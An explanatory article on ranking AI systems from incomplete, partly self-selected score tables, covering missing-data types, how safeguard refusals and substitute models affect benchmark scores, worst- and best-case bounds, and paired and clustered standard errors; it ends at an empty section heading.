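# Comparing AI systems that were tested on different, partly self-selected tasks

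## Score tables with missing results: the basic problem and its terms

AI evaluation means giving AI systems tasks and scoring the results, usually to rank the systems or to decide whether one is good enough for some use. Ranking is simple when every system attempts every task. Often, though, the systems have attempted different tasks. A developer or user with a stake in the outcome may have picked the tasks, or the system may have narrowed the set itself by declining questions. Each system's average then covers a different set of tasks, so the weaker system can have the higher average.

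Statisticians know this problem from school exams, where pupils take different tests, and from medical studies, where patients drop out. Many of the methods that help in comparing AI systems come from those two fields, and they start with a table of scores.

### The score table

A score table has one row per system and one column per task. Each cell holds the system's score on that task, or is empty if no result exists. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, calls this table a "response matrix". A score may be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or a fraction, such as the share of ten attempts that succeeded.

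A task is a single test item, such as a question, a bug to fix, or a prompt. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a system solves an issue if its code change passes the project's tests. In many published tables, the columns are whole benchmarks and the cells are percentages, because the people who ran the tests released only the totals.

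Each row in the table represents a system under test: a model together with its scaffold, settings and safeguards. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A large language model on its own produces text, so it needs a scaffold to fix a bug. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) even treats one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) also includes the stopping rule and the resource budget in what a leaderboard row summarizes.

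This adds to the gaps in a score table because few people test every model in every scaffold. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, has results for 128 pairings of 31 scaffolds and 42 models. Full coverage would take 1,302 pairings, so about nine in ten are missing, even before counting the tasks that a tested system did not attempt.

### How an average can put the weaker system first

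Suppose a benchmark has easy and hard tasks. System A attempts 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, while System B attempts 20 easy and 80 hard.

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| System B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

On the overall score A wins by 21 points. Yet B does better on the easy tasks and better on the hard ones. The overall score is a weighted average of the two success rates, and the weights differ between the rows:

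$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 80\%$$

$$\text{B: } 0.2 \times 95\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 59\%$$

A's score mostly reflects its success rate on easy tasks, and B's mostly reflects its rate on hard tasks. If both were tested on an even mix of easy and hard tasks, the order would reverse, with B scoring 72.5% and A 65%. B would also lead by 86% to 80% on A's mix and by 59% to 50% on B's. On any mix given to both systems, B would lead by between 5 and 10 points.

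This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group of data reverses in the pooled data. Edward Simpson described it in 1951. It arises here because difficulty is related both to which system attempted a task and to whether the attempt succeeded. Statisticians call such a third variable a confounder. The reversal is also a ranking flip, which occurs when the choice of tasks, data or method changes which of two systems comes first.

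A similar-looking case arises when B is better on hard tasks and A is better on easy ones. *De-paradox Tree* (2026), a paper on detecting Simpson's paradox, distinguishes this case, where the better system differs between groups, from one where the same system is better in every group but has the worse pooled score. When the better system differs between groups, no statistical adjustment can identify an overall winner until someone specifies the target task set, the tasks on which we want to know how the systems would perform. Huang illustrates this with SWE-bench. The raw score measures how many of the 500 tasks a system solved, while a score that weights each code repository equally measures its average performance across repositories, so the two scores can rank systems differently.

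The A and B example is tidier than real data. Twenty tasks is a small number, so one more failure among B's easy tasks would bring it down to 18 of 20, level with A's 90%. The example also depends on B's easy tasks being about as easy as A's, and B's hard tasks about as hard as A's, which may not be true if somebody chose the tasks within each group.

### Ability, difficulty and log-odds

Two bins, easy and hard, are a crude way to record difficulty. Statistical models give every task its own difficulty and every system its own ability, and put both on one scale. The usual unit is the log-odds, or logit: the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the simplest version, for system *i* and task *j*,

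$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \text{ability}_i - \text{difficulty}_j$$

When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0 and the chance of success is 50%. A 90% chance has log-odds of 2.20, a 95% chance 2.94, and a 40% chance −0.41. The chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Subtracting percentages can mislead because percentages are squeezed together near 0% and 100%. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures, while going from 40% to 50% reduces it by only a sixth. In the example, B's lead is larger on the hard tasks in percentage points (10 against 5) but larger on the easy tasks in log-odds (0.75 against 0.41). The formula above assumes that the true lead in log-odds is the same on every task. The data do not contradict this assumption, because two of the four cells have only 20 tasks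 and the difference between 0.75 and 0.41 could easily be due to chance.

Such a model can use an incomplete table. If system A attempted only easy tasks, the model can in principle adjust for how easy they were, provided that other results show this. Its accuracy depends on how many cells are empty and why.

### How many cells are empty

Most cells in public score tables are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores to build BenchPress, a method for predicting the missing ones. Their table of May 2026 started with 188 models and 316 benchmarks and had scores in 7.6% of its cells. They merged near-duplicates, then dropped models and benchmarks with few results, which left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and a table 23.3% full. These steps made the table fuller only by shrinking it, and they reduced the number of scores from 4,493 to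 2,604.

Organised testing leaves fewer gaps, though sometimes only slightly fewer. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs agents on nine benchmarks, but Hardy and colleagues found that only 9 of its 54 models had been tested on all nine. Even a team that sets out to run everything ends up with gaps. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) reports a test of 18 models on some 61,500 prompts in which 47,521 results (4.29%) were missing, partly because model versions had become unavailable.

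### Why they are empty

Cost is probably the most common reason for missing results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Expensive models therefore tend to get fewer of them.

Results can also be missing because of when models were tested. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding problems from programming contests, has 1,055 of them, but its older models were tested only on the 713 or 880 that existed at the time. Its score table is therefore 88.8% full, with the gaps in one corner. Benchmarks also fall out of use. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes saturation, the point at which a benchmark has become too easy to tell the latest models apart. There is then little reason to test new models on it. Tasks can also leak into training data. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer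 measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. A model from 2024 may therefore have a score only on the old benchmark and a model from late 2026 only on the new one. Leaderboards also stop being updated, as the widely cited Open LLM Leaderboard did in 2025, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

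Some cells are empty because the run was impossible or went wrong. A text-only model cannot attempt a task that consists of a picture. Outsiders cannot run a closed model on a benchmark that requires hosting the model on their own machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on 484 of the 500 tasks because Epoch could validate only those on its own infrastructure. Runs can also fail when connections time out or providers impose rate limits. A safeguard may cause the system to refuse a harmless biology question because it resembles a harmful one.

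The remaining cause of missing results is choice. Developers decide which tests to run and which results to publish, and Stanford AIMS Lab says models commonly go unevaluated where they are likely to do badly. Users also choose which tasks each system gets. A programmer who gives hard bugs to the system she trusts most and typos to the cheap one makes the trusted system look worse than it is in the resulting score table. Systems can also leave questions unanswered. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion piece to the paper of that name, reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 1% for the older o4-mini.

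### Three kinds of missingness

Whether a missing result distorts a comparison depends on why it is missing. The standard terms go back to the statistician Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which sets out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. Here, *Y* is the result that a cell holds or would have held, *X* is everything on record, such as task type, release date and the results in other cells, and *R* indicates whether the cell has a result.

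Results are missing completely at random if *R* does not depend on *Y* or *X*. Rubin's paper did not use this phrase, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, and it became standard only later. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) contains a plausible AI example. Of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 181 lacked complete results. Kearns found no link between the gaps and the models' size, date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models. When results are missing completely at random, an analyst can also average the available results and lose only precision.

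Results are missing at random if *R* may depend on *X* but, once *X* is known, does not depend on *Y*:

$$P(R \mid X, Y) = P(R \mid X)$$

The name is unfortunate because the gaps can follow a strict pattern. In LiveCodeBench, for example, whether a cell is empty depends on when the model and the problem appeared, and both dates are on record. Raw averages over such a table can mislead badly, but an analyst can correct them by comparing like with like or by estimating the missing results from the recorded ones. Rubin showed that an analyst using likelihood-based methods, which include most methods for estimating ability and difficulty, can ignore the cause of such gaps if the parameters governing the gaps are distinct from those being estimated.

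Under Rubin's definition, gaps due to dates or cost violate missing at random only if the analysis omits the date or price, or if a result's absence still depends on the result itself after the analyst adjusts for them. Stanford AIMS Lab counts such gaps as violations, which is too strict by this definition.

Results are missing not at random if *R* depends on *Y* even given everything on record. A system that declines questions it is unsure of will mostly decline ones it would have got wrong, so if the analyst leaves those cells blank, the remaining results overstate how well the system performs. The table alone doesn't contain enough information to correct for this, so the analyst has to make an assumption about the missing results, and ought to try more than one. Methods for correcting for a system's choice of questions also rest on such assumptions.

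The same cause can produce more than one kind of gap. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which simulates all three kinds, mentions safety refusals as a source of completely random gaps and, elsewhere, safety mechanisms triggered by particular items as a source of gaps that are not random. Both can be right, depending on whether the system would have done unusually well or badly on the refused tasks.

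Whether B is really ahead of A depends on why results are missing, which the score table doesn't show. If chance determined which tasks of each type each system attempted, the results are missing at random given the type, and the comparison that puts B ahead is sound apart from sampling error. But suppose that the benchmark has 100 hard tasks, and that B's developer left out 20 because B would have failed them. B's true rate on hard tasks is then 40 out of 100, the same as A's, which removes half of the case for B.

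That last difficulty applies to missing data in general. An analyst can check whether recorded traits predict the gaps, and if they do, the gaps are not completely random. But as Carpenter and Smuk explain in *Missing data*, no such check can settle whether results are missing at random or missing not at random, because that would require the missing results themselves. They recommend sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation under different plausible assumptions about the gaps.

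In parts of one experiment in *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own knowledge, 28% of results were missing because the connection to the model failed, and tests indicated that they were not missing completely at random. The main finding was a 72.9% reduction in a failure measure between two conditions. Giving extra weight to the kinds of result that were most often missing, a correction that assumes missing at random, left the figure at 72.9%. Counting every missing answer as wrong lowered it to 55.5%. When the analysis allowed whether a result was missing to depend moderately on the result itself, the reduction could be anywhere from 12.3% to 77.8%, so the direction of the effect held but its size was very uncertain.

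## Decide what is being compared and how unattempted tasks count

Even with a complete score table, two people can disagree about which AI system is best because one wants a system for tax law and the other wants one for coding. They can also disagree because one is asking about a trained model and the other about the service that a subscriber gets. A comparison therefore starts with a written claim that specifies the tasks, their weights, and the kind of system being compared. The claim also determines how to treat tasks that a system did not finish.

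### The target task set and its weights

Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) is an average with explicit weights. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, averages each system's benchmark scores within four sectors and weights the sectors by their share of US GDP:

$$\text{Index} = \frac{8.0 \times \text{Finance} + 5.6 \times \text{Coding} + 1.2 \times \text{Legal} + 0.5 \times \text{Tax}}{15.3}$$

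On November 25, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on this index and Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked third. Their sector averages were as follows.

| | Weight | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 8.0 | 73.5% | 72.6% |
| Coding | 5.6 | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| Legal | 1.2 | 25.6% | 38.0% |
| Tax | 0.5 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Index (GDP weights) | | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Equal weights | | 52.3% | 59.5% |

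Finance and coding carry 89% of the weight, and Fable leads on both. With equal weights, Gemini leads by seven points. Each ranking is correct for its weights. A law firm has no reason to care that legal services are 1.2% of GDP, and Vals AI itself calls its weighting "a vast oversimplification" of how AI might affect the economy. But an analyst who chooses the weights after seeing this table can choose the winner, so the weights should be written down first.

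The claim also needs a date, because benchmarks change. Claude Fable 5 scored 75.15% on the Vals Index in June 2026, five points more than its successor, Fable 5.2, scored in November. Between those dates, Vals AI added legal and tax benchmarks and switched to a much harder version of Terminal-Bench, so the lower score doesn't mean that the newer model is worse.

### A model, a model in a scaffold, or a product

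Which of two models does better can depend on the scaffold, although people usually compare only the models. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models in several scaffolds on 152 long professional tasks. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15.1%. In ALE-Claw, a simplified version of OpenClaw that the team wrote itself, Opus 4.7 passed 18.4% and GPT-5.4 passed 11.8%. The team ran only some pairings of model and scaffold more than once, so luck may explain part of the reversal.

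Developers also make scores harder to compare by using different scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic reported 84.3% for Claude Fable 5. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored only about 81% to 83% in the scaffold Anthropic used, which puts Fable 5 ahead. A buyer choosing between two complete tools can reasonably compare each model in the scaffold it comes with. Comparing the models themselves requires a common scaffold, and preferably several, since a scaffold can suit one model better than another. With enough pairings of models and scaffolds, an analyst can estimate the scaffold's effect separately from the model's.

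A product also includes its safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). If a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A small group of security organisations got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. But when Anthropic tested Fable 5 on cyberattack tasks with the switch to Opus 4.8 turned off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. The same trained model can therefore rank first or last in cybersecurity, depending on which product is tested.

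A product can also change while keeping its name. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, and the model later returned with stricter safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two versions on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. The score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, which was still the highest. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks that involve debugging software using the data it records about itself as it runs. The success rate on those tasks fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On another Mercor benchmark, the score barely changed.

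### Four ways to score a task that the system did not complete

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports enough figures to calculate the score under each scoring rule. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has similar safeguards. On SRE Bench, a benchmark of site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), a substitute model took over at least part of 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks) with the substitute's help and 10.69% (28 tasks) with those 195 tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone.

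| Rule for the 195 tasks | Result | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | How often does the system succeed on tasks that it handles alone? |
| Count them as failures | 28 of 262 (10.7%) | How often does a user get a solution if no substitute is available? |
| Accept the substitute's answer | 60 of 262 (22.9%) | How often does a user get a solution with the substitute switched on? |
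| Report coverage beside accuracy | 25.6% coverage, 41.8% accuracy | How much of the work does the system take on, and how well does it do that part? |

Leaving out unattempted tasks rewards a system for skipping them, unless the gaps are random or the claim is explicitly limited to the remaining tasks. The 67 tasks in the example are the ones that did not trigger a classifier, and they may have been easier or harder than the rest.

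When two systems score closely, leaving out a few tasks can change which one ranks higher. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 scenarios that both had completed. Fable averaged 92.9 and Opus 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 scenarios that Fable refused and Opus finished. If those count as zeros for Fable, its average over all 943 drops to 90.3. Opus would then lead if it averaged more than about 32 on the 26, far below its average of 92 on the others. Tessl disclosed the exclusion, so readers can do this calculation themselves.

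Counting a refusal as a failure suits a claim about usefulness, since a user who gets no answer has not been helped. It is a poor measure of what the underlying model knows, because the question may never have reached the model. Sun and colleagues limited every run to five hours, and 3.8% of runs hit the limit. Those runs are failures if the claim is about what systems can do within five hours, but their results are unknown if it is about what systems can do eventually. If the tester's own server crashes, the tester should repeat the run, or record the result as missing if that is impossible. An outage at the developer's end is also missing data for a claim about ability, but it is a failure for a claim about a service that customers rely on.

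In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a substitute's answer should count when Fable 5 switches to Opus 4.8, because the score then reflects what the model can do "as presented". That is right for a claim about the product, but the score then measures a pair of models, and sometimes only the substitute. Fable 5's classifiers blocked every task in ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, so a "Fable 5" score there with the substitute switched on would be an Opus 4.8 score. Testers should therefore record which model answered each task. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets them name up to three substitutes in order of preference. It uses a substitute only when a safety classifier refuses, and it returns the refusal if every substitute also declines.

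Coverage is the share of the target tasks that a system attempted. Reporting it beside accuracy keeps the most information, because multiplying the two gives the score with gaps counted as failures (25.6% × 41.8% = 10.7%). The two figures don't by themselves rank two systems when one attempts more and the other is more accurate. Coverage also depends on what counts as an attempt. In LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, which covers tests on biological data, most refusals on several benchmarks came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. Counting these unanswered runs as attempts raises coverage and lowers accuracy.

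### The Claude Fable 5 results of June 2026

Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Evaluators ran into them more often, since science and security questions are common in benchmarks. When the safeguards triggered in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 took over automatically. Through the programming interface (API), which most evaluators used, testers got a refusal unless they had turned on the substitute. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, adds that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

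Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports frequent refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions, so the company ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a substitute. The pair scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which was then the second-highest score. Vals AI also published scores that count every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the GPQA Diamond score was then 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

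If these two figures come from the same runs, they give a range for Fable 5's coverage. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the 37.6-point difference, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It must also have answered at least the 55.6% that it got right. Its coverage was therefore between 55.6% and 62.4%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89%. Its drop to 94th place came from the refusals rather than from a collapse in scientific knowledge.

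On the Vals Index, the same change of rule made almost no difference. Fable 5's score went from 75.15% to 74.92%, and it stayed in first place, about five points ahead of Opus 4.8. The score barely changed because the index in June consisted of finance and coding benchmarks, and included only one of the four benchmarks that Vals AI names as mainly affected by the substitute, Terminal-Bench 2.1. A biology laboratory would have been badly wrong to conclude from the index alone that the safeguards hardly mattered, though this was true for a bank.

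Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, accepted Opus 4.8's answers throughout. Fable 5 came first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from another company. Opus 4.8 had stepped in on about 8% of the tasks. The share was 2% on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office and other professional work, and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions.

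On that exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, over seven points more than Opus 4.8 alone. Artificial Analysis gave no score with refusals counted as failures, but readers can work out the range. If Opus 4.8 correctly answered all of the 9% of questions that Fable 5 refused, Fable 5 itself earned only 44%, which could put it slightly behind Opus 4.8's score of just under 46%. If Opus 4.8 answered them correctly at its usual rate, it contributed about four points, and Fable 5 would still have led with about 49%. The second case is much more likely, although the refused questions were not a random sample.

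In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun and colleagues report pass rates of 22.0% for Fable 5 in Claude Code, 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 amounts to about three tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* splits Fable 5's result by whether Opus 4.8 stepped in. On the tasks Fable 5 handled alone, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. Fable 5's pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in. GPT-5.5 was therefore slightly ahead both on all tasks and on those Fable 5 handled alone.

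The article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which doesn't fit its other numbers. An overall rate of 22.0% requires Opus 4.8 to have stepped in on only about 15%. Perhaps the 35% counts something broader, such as every task with at least one flagged message. The discrepancy matters if refusals count as failures, because Fable 5's pass rate would be about 19% with the smaller share but about 15%, below Opus 4.8's, with the larger one.

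The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, left the cell for Fable 5 empty. Anthropic required all users of the model to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation would not expose its private test questions on those terms. The gap has nothing to do with how well the model would have done, so it should not count as a failure.

Evaluators have since become more open about the rule they use. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, and Fable 5.1, Vals AI ran the models with substitutes and also stated what the scores would be without them. The choice of rule changes which model leads on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5.1 leads by 85.02% to 84.64% with substitutes, but Opus 5 leads by 81.27% to 79.03% when substitute-assisted tasks count as failures. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, and the two models ran at different effort settings.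 The comparison is further complicated because Opus 5 was one of Fable 5.1's substitutes. Artificial Analysis continued to include substitutes' answers, which made up about 4% of the output for Fable 5.1, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The issue will persist as long as developers use such safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that many cybersecurity and biology queries still go to less capable models.

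### Worst-case and best-case bounds

When the claim concerns what a system would have done on tasks it did not complete, the analyst can at least work out the extremes. Suppose the target set has *N* tasks, the system solved *s* of them, and *m* have no result. If it would have failed all the missing tasks, its score is the lower bound *L*. If it would have solved them all, its score is the upper bound *U*:

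$$L = \frac{s}{N} \qquad\qquad U = \frac{s+m}{N}$$

The bounds differ by *m/N*, the share of tasks without a result. Economists call them Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who developed the approach. They require no assumption about why the results are missing.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 makes a convenient example. OpenAI reported that the model solved 54.6% of SWE-bench Verified, but on 477 of the 500 tasks, because the other 23 would not run on its infrastructure. That is about 260 solved tasks, so

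$$L = \frac{260}{500} \approx 52\% \qquad\qquad U = \frac{260+23}{500} \approx 57\%$$

OpenAI gave the older GPT-4o 33.2%. Even if GPT-4o had not been run on the same 23 tasks and would have solved them all, its score would be only about 36%. GPT-4.1's lower bound is far above that, so GPT-4.1 ranks higher whatever the missing results would have been. But a rival that solved 275 of all 500 tasks (55%) could not be ranked against GPT-4.1, because its score would be slightly higher than GPT-4.1's average but still within GPT-4.1's bounds. GPT-4.1 would overtake it by solving 16 of the 23 missing tasks. That is a higher success rate than GPT-4.1 achieved on the other tasks, but it is possible, since technical trouble with a task has no obvious connection to its difficulty.

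System A is certain to be ahead of system B on the target set only if A's lower bound exceeds B's upper bound. Neither Fable 5.1 nor Opus 5 meets this condition against the other on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Substitutes assisted on 23 of Fable 5.1's 267 tasks, so its bounds run from 79.0% to 87.6%. Opus 5's run from 81.3% to at least 84.6%, inside Fable 5.1's range. The data cannot show which would do better without a substitute or a refusal. Fable 5's bounds on GPQA Diamond, from 55.6% to at least 93.2%, are almost too wide to be useful.

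Wide bounds reflect what the results alone can establish, but an analyst can narrow them by adding assumptions. If a system would do no better on the missing tasks than on the ones it attempted, the upper bound falls to its accuracy on attempted tasks, which is 54.6% for GPT-4.1. This assumption is often plausible when a system declines questions it is unsure of, but there is little reason to believe it when a classifier blocks questions by subject. Statistical corrections for selection can narrow the range further, but they require stronger assumptions.

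None of these bounds account for random variation. They apply only to the tasks and runs in the table, and a second run of the same system could give a different *s*.

### A count of successes needs a list of attempts

The bounds need *N*, which some results don't report. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. The remaining 719 are an extraordinary body of work, but without *N*, we can infer little from the count about how often the model succeeds.

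The right unit is the problem, not the manuscript, since the 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The success rate was therefore about 9%, if partial progress counts as success. The same 372 would have been 37% of 1,000 attempted problems, or less than 1% of 40,000.

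Even the total is not enough to compare the model with another one. Suppose a rival laboratory reports that its system solved 100 of 500 problems. That 20% rate is twice that of OpenAI's model, but the laboratory may have chosen easier problems or spent days on each, while OpenAI's model mostly got one prompt. To find out which system is better, someone would have to run both on the same problems with the same budget. They would need a list of the problems OpenAI's model attempted, including the roughly 3,600 on which it produced nothing to publish. For each problem, the list should give the number of tries and whether the model reached a full solution, partial progress or nothing.

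## Compare on shared tasks and within task types

The simplest sound way to compare two systems is to use only the tasks that both attempted, so that neither gains from being tested on easier tasks. If they share too few tasks, an analyst can compare them within each task type and give each type the same weight for both systems.

### The difference on each shared task

Suppose two systems share *n* tasks, and let *d* be the first system's score minus the second's on a given task. The estimated lead is the average of these differences, and its standard error is

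$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary from one sample of similar tasks to another. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation whenever two models have answered the same questions. The unpaired alternative treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests:

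$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}$$

For example, suppose systems C and D attempt the same 100 tasks, with these results.

| | D succeeds | D fails |
|---|---|---|
| C succeeds | 46 | 14 |
| C fails | 4 | 36 |

C solves 60 tasks and D solves 50. The unpaired standard error is 7.0 points, so the interval for C's 10-point lead runs from −4 to 24, and the lead could be due to chance. Pairing the results by task reduces the standard error to 4.1 points and narrows the interval to 2 to 18, which excludes zero. Pairing helps because C and D mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a harder or easier sample would move both scores together, with little change in the difference. Testing C and D on separate samples would require almost 300 tasks each to measure the lead as precisely.

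Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likens the unpaired case to two exams from different years, where the higher mark may only mean that the exam was easier. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging several answers per problem lowers this to 2 to 4 points, because averaging removes much of the luck in individual answers. Wang also found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one system's score. A reader who has only the total scores can therefore judge roughly whether a gap is noise, if both systems ran the same tasks.

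Comparing more systems makes it more likely that at least one false difference will appear. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six similar models on 1,497 shared questions. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly at the 5% level, but only 3 did after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In a simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time.

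### Related tasks count for less

The paired formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks in the example were really 50 pairs of near-duplicates, each with identical results, they would carry only as much information as 50 tasks. The standard error would rise from 4.1 to 5.8 points, and the interval would include zero again. Miller's clustered formula allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group *g* of related tasks before squaring them:

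$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The size of the correction for clustering depends on the benchmark. Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Clustering is also weak on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from a dozen code repositories. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that for the median system, only 3.4% of the variance in results lay between repositories.

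Having few groups is a problem even when clustering is weak. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two scaffold conditions for one model, Qwen3.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the solve rate was 17 percentage points higher in one condition, with an interval of 10 to 20 points from resampling whole repositories. That condition did better in six repositories, worse in none and the same in five. A test that counted each repository once narrowly missed significance after correction. The gain on these tasks is convincing, but there is less evidence that it would carry over to other projects.

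### What a comparison on shared tasks leaves out

Keeping only the tasks that every system shares can discard a lot of data. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a comparison that requires all nine benchmarks excludes 45 of the 54 models. Comparing each pair of systems on the tasks that pair shares keeps more data, but the results can be circular, with C beating D, D beating E, and E beating C, each on different tasks.

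The shared tasks may also differ from the target tasks. They tend to be older, and they exclude anything that one system could not run or that its safeguards blocked. Even a full benchmark can be a poor match for the target tasks. According to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), 46% of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a Python web framework. A precisely measured difference between systems on those tasks may be of little use to a team that writes software for phones.

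Analysts can check for a mismatch by comparing the tasks they kept with the ones they dropped. *RealSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, kept 381 tasks from a pool of 1,229. One model solved the kept tasks no more often than the dropped ones, and the kept tasks did not involve smaller code changes or concentrate more heavily in particular repositories. Such a check is reassuring, but it covers only measured traits.

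### Compare within task types, then reweight

Stratification means sorting tasks into types, or strata, and comparing systems within each one. To get an overall score, the analyst gives every system the same mix of types. If *w* is a type's share of the target task set and *p* is the system's success rate on that type, then

$$\text{Score} = \sum_t w_t\,p_t \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2\,\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{n_t}}$$

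where *n* is the number of tasks of that type that the system attempted. The standard error formula assumes independent tasks. It shows the price of stratifying finely: narrow types make the tasks within them more alike but leave fewer of each, and a type with a large weight and a handful of tasks makes the whole score unreliable. If a system attempted no tasks of some type, the score cannot be calculated at all without a further assumption.

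Task types can also be levels of difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes rewriting benchmark questions in different writing styles. Hard questions were less likely to produce a usable rewrite, so the rewritten set had too many easy ones. To correct this, the paper rates each original question's difficulty by the average performance of all the models, then restores each difficulty level to its original share of the total.

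The effect of the task mix on a ranking depends on the systems compared. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), Llama-3-70B-Instruct led 14 other models by about ten points under each of three mixes of school and university subjects, all chosen in advance. In *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), which compares methods for finding the right tool for an agent, reweighting two kinds of query changed which method led. An analyst should therefore also show the result under a second mix.

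### Coding agents and the jobs that users give them

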